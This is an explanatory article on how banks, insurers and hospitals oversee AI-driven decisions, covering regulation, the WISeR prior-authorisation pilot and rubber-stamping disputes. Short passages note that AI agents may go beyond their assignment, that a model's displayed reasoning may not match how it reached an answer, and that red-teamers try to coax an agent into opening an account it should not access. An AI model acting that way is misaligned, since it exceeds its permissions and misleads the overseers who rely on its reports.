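# Human oversight and adjustment of AI decisions in finance and healthcare

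## How AI decisions are made in banks, insurers and hospitals, and where people can intervene

Banks, insurers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which insurance claims to pay and which patient a doctor should see next. Sometimes the software's output takes effect automatically, and sometimes a staff member reads it and then decides. Both count as AI decisions, because a person can sign off on a decision that the software has in effect made. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's institutions, a human choice amounts to an automated one when the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own checks "automation bias".

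*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor an AI system and intervene, so that harm becomes less likely and less severe. By this definition, a nurse who happens to notice a wrong dose is not doing oversight unless the hospital has made such checks part of her job. An intervention may adjust a single decision, a setting that governs thousands of decisions, or the model itself.

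### A loan application

Someone applies to a bank for a £5,000 loan. The bank gathers the application form (income, rent, employment), the applicant's credit file (debts, missed payments) and perhaps their current account transactions. The bank or a supplier has fitted a model to the histories of past borrowers, and the model uses this information to estimate the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay).

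Before a system's score can be used to make a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the action changes. Suppose a bank earns £400 if a customer repays and loses £3,600 on average if the customer defaults. With a default probability of *p*, the loan makes money on average when (1 − *p*) × 400 is greater than *p* × 3,600, which means *p* must be below 400 ÷ (400 + 3,600), or 10%. The bank would therefore lend to an applicant at 7% but not to one at 12%. Real lenders add other rules, such as affordability and fraud checks, and a cautious board may want a cut-off below 10%. Some lenders also pass cases close to the threshold to a human underwriter, which is known as deferral.

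Lending decisions take effect quickly. An approved applicant may have the money the same day, while a refused one goes to a more expensive lender or goes without a loan.

### A deterioration alert

Patients on an ordinary hospital ward sometimes get worse over a few hours, from sepsis or failing lungs, while the signs are scattered across their records. Nurses have long watched for this with charts that add up points for pulse, breathing rate and similar measurements. A deterioration model uses more data, including vital signs, blood results, age and diagnoses. Every hour or so, it recalculates the probability that the patient will need intensive care or die within the next day. When that probability crosses a set threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's screen or a doctor's phone. The clinician goes to the bedside and may order tests, start antibiotics, call the intensive care team, or conclude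 that the patient is fine.

The alert affects only which patients a clinician checks, and the clinician still chooses the treatment. But if the score stays low in a patient who is getting worse, the software doesn't prompt anyone to check.

### Two ways to be wrong

Both models estimate the risk of a bad event, and a case is "positive" when its score crosses the threshold. A false positive is a warning about an event that would not have happened, and a false negative is an event that happens without a warning. The numbers below are invented and apply to either 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate, or 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 50 will default.

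| Result | Cases | On the ward | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 40 | Alert, and the patient is deteriorating | Refused, and would have defaulted |
| False positive | 90 | Alert, but the patient is stable | Refused, but would have repaid |
| False negative | 10 | No alert, but the patient deteriorates | Approved, then defaults |
| True negative | 860 | No alert, and the patient is stable | Approved, and repays |

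A nurse who answers all 130 alerts finds a stable patient about seven times in ten. Lowering the threshold might catch 46 of the 50 deteriorating patients, but it would also produce 240 false alarms, so about five in six alerts would be false. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better model or better data.

The two errors also harm different people. At the bank, a false negative loses the lender money, while a false positive denies a creditworthy applicant a loan. The 10% calculation above includes the £400 the bank fails to earn on that loan, but not the applicant's own loss.

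Some errors are hard to count. When a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, that person never gets the chance to repay the loan, so the bank's records don't show the mistake. In a hospital, by contrast, a correct alert can look false in the statistics if prompt treatment prevents the patient's collapse.

### Scores, texts and actions

What people can oversee depends on the system's output. A scoring model, like the two above, produces a number for each case, which staff can later compare with events. For example, they can check whether about seven in a hundred of the borrowers scored at about 7% defaulted. Finding out why a particular applicant got a particular score is much harder. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, gives the example of a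 retail lender whose model combines hundreds of inputs in ways that its own staff cannot fully trace.

A generative model produces new text or images, such as a summary of a claim file, a draft letter or a note of a consultation. Often there is no single right answer to compare the output with, so a reviewer has to check it against the source documents and look for invented content. This takes time, which organisations usually buy the tool to save. One regional bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies cut the time needed to prepare a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with a little over 80% accuracy, so an approver who didn't check its figures would sometimes rely on wrong ones.

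Asking a model to show its reasoning is of limited help, because research shows that the displayed steps may differ from those that produced the answer. The same draft describes an insurer that asks its claims assistant to show its reasoning but, aware of this research, gives the tool to only some of its claims staff, has a qualified person check every output before use, and sends no output directly to customers.

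An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools and accounts that its deployer has opened to it. It can repeat a task, do steps in the wrong order or go beyond its assignment, and money may have moved before anyone reads the record. Overseers must therefore check the agent's permissions and intermediate steps as well as the final result. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority worries most about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The Financial Stability Board suggested in its June draft that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped the idea in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of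 agentic AI* (2026), on the grounds that agents do not reason as humans do and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. In the final text, the board asks firms to define risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

What the human approves matters a good deal. A large bank described in the June draft runs an agent that spots new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. Analysts approve every rule before it goes live, but nobody needs to approve each payment that a rule then stops. The bank handles millions of payments a day.

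### Five places to step in

The earliest chance to intervene comes before release. In validation, people who did not build the model test whether it is fit for its intended use. A bank can run the model on old applications whose outcomes it knows. A hospital can have the model score its patients for some months with the alerts off, then compare the scores with what happened. Red-teaming, which also starts before release but can continue afterwards, is an organised attempt to make an AI system fail so that the failures can be fixed. For example, testers may try to persuade an AI agent to open an account it should not access.

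Institutions can also adjust the threshold. A bank can tighten it in a recession, and a hospital can set it for each ward according to how many alerts the nurses can answer. A small adjustment changes the outcome for many people without anyone reviewing their files.

In an individual case, a person can override the system by replacing its decision. An underwriter may approve the applicant at 12% because the missed payments date from a hospital stay. A doctor may dismiss an alert because the patient's pulse is racing from a walk down the corridor. The EDPS considers this the most consequential moment, the last at which someone can stop an output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues put more weight on the slower work alongside it. In their scheme, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches many reports for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as data or outcomes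 change) and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The slower work is necessary because overrides can correct false alarms on the ward but not missed alerts.

Having the means to intervene is only one of four conditions for effective oversight that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts from earlier work. The overseer must also know enough to recognise the problem, be in command of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly.

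People can complain after a decision is made. An applicant whom a bank refuses can ask for the reasons, send in a missing payslip, and get a new answer. Hospital patients are in a weaker position, because many will not know that a score existed, and a correction comes too late for those the system missed. An investigation may still protect later patients.

Finally, people can stop the system. The bank then returns to manual underwriting or an older scorecard, and the hospital ward goes back to using its charts. This works only if the organisation still has staff who can use these methods.

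### The names for these arrangements

Regulators and companies have terms for how people and AI divide the work. The definitions below follow the Financial Stability Board's June draft, which uses the term "AI-in-the-loop" for AI-assisted monitoring.

| Form of oversight | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when needed, for instance when the system reports low confidence | Staff take over from a chatbot when a customer becomes frustrated |
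| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the system has, set its limits and manage its overall effect | Governing an AI agent |
| AI-assisted monitoring | Respond to warnings from software that watches the AI system | An automatic warning that accuracy has fallen |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or cut its permissions, fully or by degrees | Disabling a trading algorithm |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and put wrong decisions right | A customer appeals against a refused loan |

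One organisation will usually combine several of these. The labels describe an arrangement on paper, so two firms with a human in the loop may work very differently. For example, an insurer described in the same draft receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment. Its staff used to need one to three days for each. Software now drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. This counts as having a "human in the loop" whether the team really checks the draft or approves it without examination, which is known as rubber-stamping.

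### Who is responsible, and for what

Governments regulated finance and medicine closely long before AI arrived. Depositors and policyholders cannot check whether a bank or insurer will keep its promises, and one bank's failure can cause others to fail. Patients can seldom judge a treatment for themselves, and some medical errors are irreversible. When AI is introduced in either sector, somebody is therefore already responsible for the outcome.

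Four parties matter in these decisions. The provider builds or sells the AI system, and the deployer is the bank, insurer or hospital that uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. The supervisor is the public authority that sets or enforces the rules, such as a financial regulator or a medical device agency. The affected person is the applicant, policyholder or patient. Each knows something the others do not. The provider knows how it built the system, but only partly how it works; the vendor behind the claims assistant mentioned above concedes that it does not fully understand how its model reaches an output. The deployer knows its own customers or wards, and the affected person knows whether the information in the file is correct.

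Nobody can test a system against a goal as vague as "lend responsibly". Somebody has to turn it into statements that data could show to be false, for example that borrowers can afford the repayments after paying for rent and food, that actual defaults stay within a stated margin of predicted defaults, and that creditworthy applicants from different ethnic groups face similar refusal rates. The retail lender in the Financial Stability Board's example took this approach. Its consumer compliance experts examined the model's inputs and outputs and removed some features that were harmless in themselves but correlated with characteristics the lender may not use. Because the lender could not fully explain the model, it also required better performance, planned frequent monitoring, and ran the old model alongside the new one to compare them.

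Translating an institution's goals into a model's rules always loses something, and the checks on the model can conflict. When two groups default at different rates, no imperfect model can make its refusals equally reliable in both groups and also give both the same rates of false positives and false negatives. This is a mathematical limit, so reviewers cannot remove it by correcting individual cases. Hospitals face a milder conflict, because catching every deteriorating patient calls for a lower alert threshold, while not overwhelming nurses calls for a higher one.

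### Four views of where control should lie

People who accept all of the above still disagree about who should have the last word. There are four main views.

- A qualified person, such as an underwriter or a doctor, should decide each case and treat the system's output as advice.
- The managers of the whole system should hold control, through tests, limits and monitoring, because many faults show up only across thousands of cases.
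- The person affected should receive reasons and have a way to contest the decision.
- The machine should act alone within limits that people have set in advance.

These views depend partly on values and partly on four factual questions: whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, whether overriding it makes decisions better or worse, whether red-teaming finds failures before they affect patients and customers, and whether people can correct or stop a running system before it does harm.

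## The view that a qualified person should decide each case

Many doctors, lawyers and patient advocates think that when a bank refuses someone a loan, or an insurer stops paying for a patient's care, a particular person should be answerable for the decision. In their view, software may advise, but someone with the right training must examine the case and decide.

People who hold this view argue partly that a person can find out relevant facts that a model has no data on. If a model estimates an applicant's probability of default at 12%, that figure doesn't show whether she is one of the 12 in 100 who will fail to repay. An underwriter can phone her and ask about things that are not in the data. Similarly, two 85-year-olds with the same medical history may each break a hip, but one will go home to a daughter and a ground-floor bedroom, and the other to an empty flat up three flights of stairs.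 A model without data on their living arrangements will forecast the same number of days in rehabilitation for both.

A person can also be held responsible for the decision. If a doctor wrongly refuses care, a court can question her and a licensing board can revoke her license, but neither can do that to a model. When no one person made the decision, the model's provider can blame the deployer's settings while the deployer blames the model.

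The person must also have the power to approve a request. A call-centre worker who only reads a refusal off a screen isn't making the decision. Supporters of this view insist most strongly on having such a person decide refusals, because the refused person bears the loss and the institution may never discover its mistake. In a paper for a 2026 policy summit of the American Medical Informatics Association, Kannry, Koski and Toscos (2026) say that AI must never be the sole basis for denying care. They would rather AI helped overworked clinicians prepare their requests to insurers.

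Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and two underwriters may treat the same applicant differently, which a model with fixed settings would not do. Supporters accept these drawbacks when a decision could ruin someone's finances or health, and lawmakers have partly agreed.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include credit scoring of individuals, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the AI in many medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the Act's rule on human oversight, a provider must supply such a system in a form that lets its overseers:

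- understand what it can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

An underwriter who oversees a credit model would need to know, for instance, that its training data included few self-employed borrowers. She would also need to be able to approve an applicant the model had rejected.

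But Article 14 does not require a person to review every decision. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, so a bank could probably comply by having staff monitor a credit model and step in when they see a problem. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

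The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

The provision on automation bias is weak for a similar reason. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so deals poorly with bias caused by the system's design or the context in which people use it. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the bank decides how many files each underwriter must clear in a day.

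None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists, including credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess compliance.

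The same regulation largely exempts older systems. A credit model that a private bank puts into service in November 2027 will come under Article 14 only if someone later makes significant changes to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The conditions for health data are stricter. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the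 person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee press the last button. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, because the bank could not explain the score and the bureau, which could, would claim to have decided nothing.

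The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had noted that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. A loan officer reviewed the application but rarely changed the outcome. Under the judgment, adding such an officer does not take the decision out of Article 22.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may fully automate most significant decisions about people, as long as they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. A British bank can therefore refuse a loan automatically and involve a person only on request, while a hospital has much less freedom to automate decisions. Under the Act, a decision still counts as solely automated if no human involvement in it was "meaningful", so having someone merely press the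 last button does not exempt it.

### American rules on clinical software and denials

US federal law gives people no general right to a human decision. A lender that refuses credit must give reasons, but a person does not have to make the decision. Healthcare has stricter rules.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it falls under an exemption that Congress created in 2016 for some decision-support tools. The agency revised its guidance on that exemption in January 2026. Exempt software must meet four criteria:

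- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, for example a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

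To make independent review possible, the FDA expects developers to explain in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on, how well it performed in testing and what information about the patient is missing. A doctor can check a list of treatments that cites a guideline for each, but can do little to check a score calculated from hundreds of interacting inputs.

The FDA had wanted exempt software to offer a choice of options, but under its 2026 guidance it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The agency remains strict about time-critical use, because a doctor with minutes to act has no time to examine the software's reasoning. Software that warns that a ward patient is about to collapse would therefore probably still count as a device.

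In effect, the exemption lets the doctor's check replace the regulator's. If doctors can check the basis of a recommendation but don't, nobody outside the company has examined it.

States have focused on insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to review requests for care, but only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely only on group data. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse determinations, even in part. Nebraska forbids insurers to make AI the sole basis of a denial, a rule that a doctor's quick signature might satisfy. Arizona's law covers how the doctor decides, requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent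 judgement.

These laws leave out many people because states generally cannot impose such rules on the health plans that large employers fund themselves, or on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicare Advantage, has its own rules for it. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they could not end a patient's care based only on a software forecast of how long the patient would need it.

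### WISeR: a review protocol in use

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required doctors to get prior authorisation, meaning the insurer's approval before treatment. In January 2026 CMS began piloting the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI to review requests for 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor may treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

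The CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how a company must handle a request.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who reviews | A clinician must carry out a medical review before the company refuses a request for failing Medicare's coverage criteria |
| What the reviewer uses | The request, the supporting documents from the patient's record, and Medicare's published criteria for the service |
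| Time allowed | Normally three days from receipt, or two if delay could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery |
| Record of reasons | A letter to the doctor, with a copy to the patient, that explains the refusal in detail |
| Second look | Unlimited resubmissions, and on request a call with a clinician who has expertise in the condition |
| After the call | A decision, within 24 hours at the latest |

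The CMS protocol has most of what a good protocol needs, but two details are less reassuring. CMS asks the reviewing clinician to "confirm" that the request fails the criteria, which is a different task from deciding it afresh. A three-day limit caps how long a review may take but doesn't ensure that it lasts more than a few seconds.

CMS's payment method has drawn the most criticism. The companies earn a share of the spending their refusals avert. According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, they earn nothing from a refusal if a resubmission or an appeal overturns it. An explanation of the design on Warren County, NJ's website lists further deterrents: CMS audits the decisions, can expel inaccurate companies, and pays only once per patient however often the doctor resubmits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, found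 that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%. A company still profits from a wrong refusal if nobody contests it and no audit catches it.

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies about early problems between January and March. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. In Arizona, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters. It questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health in Washington state, where some letters were blank or incomplete. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical review.

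The letters don't show what happened to individual patients. In an April survey that Hanson cites, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. The records EFF obtained include a request that went unanswered for 83 days and complaints from doctors whose patients had waited in severe pain.

Some evidence suggests that a doctor's review changes outcomes. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* relays Washington Post figures for Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the ones that initially failed. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed the first pass, so they were evidently not rubber-stamping the refusals. By these figures, the first pass stopped more requests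 that a physician would approve than requests that a physician would refuse, although some of the doctors who made the requests may have sent in missing documents before the review. In Washington state, by contrast, EFF reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and that Virtix and one other company together refused over 20,000.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the latest results, which Neprash and Barnett published in *JAMA* in October 2026 and which measure the amount of treatment. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so the programme probably caused the drop. The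 effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful. The figures also don't separate refusals from requests that doctors never made. Having a clinician review every refusal would not help patients whose doctors decided that a request wasn't worth the trouble.

In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the programme in effect gives the companies authority to decide some Medicare claims. In June, a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for each state's refusal rates, appeal rates and waiting times. A House committee voted that month to cut off the programme's money, but the bill stalled. A Senate attempt to repeal the programme failed in July by 46 votes to 50. According to Hanson, the stopgap law that keeps WISeR running expires on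 11 December 2026, which gives its opponents another chance to stop it.

### Rubber-stamping at Cigna and UnitedHealth

The main objection to case review is that a company can assign a qualified person to every case and still let the machine decide. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) notes a rise in reports of blanket denials made with the help of AI. Two disputes show how this can happen.

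Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses Cigna will pay for. When the two don't match, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors for refusal. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that the doctors signed off these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

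Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and speeds up payment for routine tests and treatments. It also said its doctors do these reviews after treatment, so nobody goes without care as a result. That last point is fair, but the patient may still receive the bill. Whether a matching list counts as AI makes little difference to the oversight problem, because the doctor's signature would mean just as little with a more sophisticated model. Patients have sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

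The UnitedHealth dispute is about pressure on staff. UnitedHealth's former subsidiary brand naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database to forecast how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026) sets out the claims in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

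According to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. An employee may know that a patient lives up three flights of stairs, but she could lose her job for acting on it.

UnitedHealth says that the lawsuit has no merit and that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff tell families and carers what support a patient may need, while decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The reported target is hard to reconcile with that description. Humana, which faces a similar suit over the same tool, has replied that only physicians make its adverse coverage decisions. Even if that is true, it does not show how freely the physicians decide.

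No court has ruled on whether the allegations against UnitedHealth are true. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the breach of contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case was still going in September 2026. Potter reports that by then the court had made the company hand over internal information.

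The complaint puts nH Predict's error rate at 90%, the most quoted number in the case, because about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned. But it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%.

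Figures for all of Medicare Advantage give a firmer minimum for the share of refusals that are overturned. Potter notes that insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, so at least about one refusal in ten was overturned, whether software or a person had made it.

### What would make review meaningful

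Defenders of case review reply that nobody at Cigna meaningfully reviewed those claims. They want review defined precisely enough to show when a company has not done it. EU data protection authorities took a first step in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which rule out token review. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

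A staffing plan has to allow enough time for each review. Ten minutes for each of 300,000 claims comes to 50,000 hours, or roughly 170 full-time doctors over two months. No insurer would hire that many doctors to check routine blood tests, but it could pay small claims automatically and have its doctors review the expensive ones. Regulators are also asking for faster answers. Undark (2026) reports that new deadlines for prior authorisation took effect in January 2026 for most public-sector health plans. If there are too few reviewers to meet a deadline, cases may pile up, as in New Jersey, or reviewers may sign off on them as quickly as they did at Cigna.

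**Authority** means that a reviewer can disagree with the software without being penalized. An employer that sets targets for how often reviewers agree with a forecast takes that authority away, even if the job description grants it. Pay can also create a conflict of interest. WISeR's clinicians can approve any request that meets the criteria, but they work for companies that earn money from refusals. Paying the companies for each completed review, whatever the decision, would remove that conflict.

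The reviewer also needs the whole file, including anything the patient's own doctor has sent, and enough knowledge of the condition to judge the case. WISeR promises a clinician with expertise in the condition only when the treating doctor asks for a call, after the patient has already been refused once. Some designers would also hide the software's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view. Experiments can test whether this makes reviewers more accurate.

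Written reasons should mention something that is true of this patient and not of most others. "Not medically necessary" would fit any file. "The physiotherapist's notes of 4 May show that she climbs stairs unaided" depends on details in the notes. A generative model could also write that sentence from the notes, so it is useful for the computer system to log whether the reviewer opened the documents and for how long. ProPublica could report the figure of 1.2 seconds only because Cigna's internal documents contained it.

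An organisation can't tell a good reviewer from an idle one by how often she overrides the software, since a reviewer who never disagrees may be working with an excellent model. A better test is to have a second clinician decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first result. If the second clinician would reverse 50 refusals in 1,000 and the regular reviewers reversed two, the regular reviewers are probably not examining the cases. An organisation can also mix in old cases in which it knows the software was wrong and count how many its reviewers catch. The sample should include approvals, because most of the American rules require a clinician only for refusals, and a bank that wrongly approves a loan can leave the borrower with a debt he cannot repay.

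Finally, a protocol has to cover days when reviewers have more cases than they can handle. In New Jersey the cases piled up and patients waited. In Ohio the WISeR company, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Medicare may have paid for some useless injections, but nobody in Ohio would have lost needed treatment because of a decision no clinician had made. A bank can't approve every loan, because that would ruin it and some of its customers. It would have to let applicants wait or lend by simpler rules that its staff can apply.

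## The view that control belongs at the level of the whole system

Suppose borrowers whom a bank's credit model scores at a 7% risk of default have started defaulting at a rate of 11%. An underwriter who approved 20 of them would expect one or two defaults and see about two, so she couldn't tell that anything had changed, however carefully she read the files. Across 1,000 such loans, the bank would expect 70 defaults and see about 110. If borrowers default independently, luck would rarely move that total by more than about 16, so an analyst could tell that the model is wrong.

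Many risk managers and some regulators think that control over AI decisions belongs with the people who manage the whole system. They want the organisation to test the system before release, limit what it may decide, monitor its results, and make a senior manager accountable for those results.

An underwriter who overrides the model helps one applicant, whereas a manager who corrects the model also corrects every later decision. Reviewers never see some faults, such as missed alerts on a hospital ward. A lender may also have a plausible reason for each refusal yet refuse creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as those from another, a pattern that is visible only when someone compares the groups' refusal rates.

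Most supporters would keep some case review. They treat it as one safeguard among several, and they want evidence that it works.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms public bodies use, including the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The policies depend on people to spot and correct an algorithm's bad outputs. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people mostly can't do this.

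He thought the policies could even do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, which makes it easier to adopt one it should have rejected. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a system she didn't choose and can't fix.

Green wanted to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm to inform. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that this kind of oversight works, for instance from an experiment with the staff who would do it. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. An agency that failed either test could not use the algorithm, even if it added a human reviewer.

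A bank could easily adopt the first half of this proposal. Before telling its regulator that underwriters are a safeguard, it could add 50 applications with known errors to their work and count how many they catch. The second half, public approval, has no real equivalent in a private company, whose board answers to shareholders and whose dealings with regulators are largely confidential. System-level control in banking therefore lacks an element that Green considered essential.

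### Doubts about the human in the loop

Financial firms have reached a similar view for more practical reasons. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, with UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. According to its summary (Bank of England, 2026), participants said that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk managers to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They also doubted that validators could keep tracing how a model turns inputs into outputs as models become more complex.

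These firms have a financial interest in the answer because reviewers cost money. But members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), have raised the same problem. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, one member warned that errors may become difficult to detect as firms use more AI, and that firms may therefore need to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs. At the June meeting, according to the Bank, members observed that a human in the loop may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more "wargaming", in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unfamiliar data to see how its system responds.

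Officials have become openly sceptical too. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to retain overall accountability. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said that firms probably can't expect to have a person approve everything an AI agent does.

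She was talking about software that may make trades or payments many times a second. A bank that receives 200 mortgage applications a day can afford to have someone read them, so her remark doesn't settle whether the bank should.

### Model risk management, step by step

Banks already have a method for controlling their models as a group, called model risk management. American regulators set it out in 2011 in SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, has replaced that document but keeps the main steps.

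A bank starts with an inventory of its models. For each one, the inventory typically records the purpose, the data sources, the person responsible, the known weaknesses and any other models that depend on it. The Financial Stability Board found that some large banks have dedicated software for this, while some banks with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets. The inventory helps a bank find problems that its models share. If five models take income figures from one supplier, an error by that supplier affects all five.

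Staff then rate each model by its materiality, or how much depends on it. Under SR 26-2, materiality combines the model's exposure (for example, the size of the loan portfolio it affects) with the importance of its purpose. A model that decides £2 billion of loans a year needs thorough testing, while one that chooses which customers receive a newsletter may need only an inventory entry and an occasional check that nobody is using it for something else.

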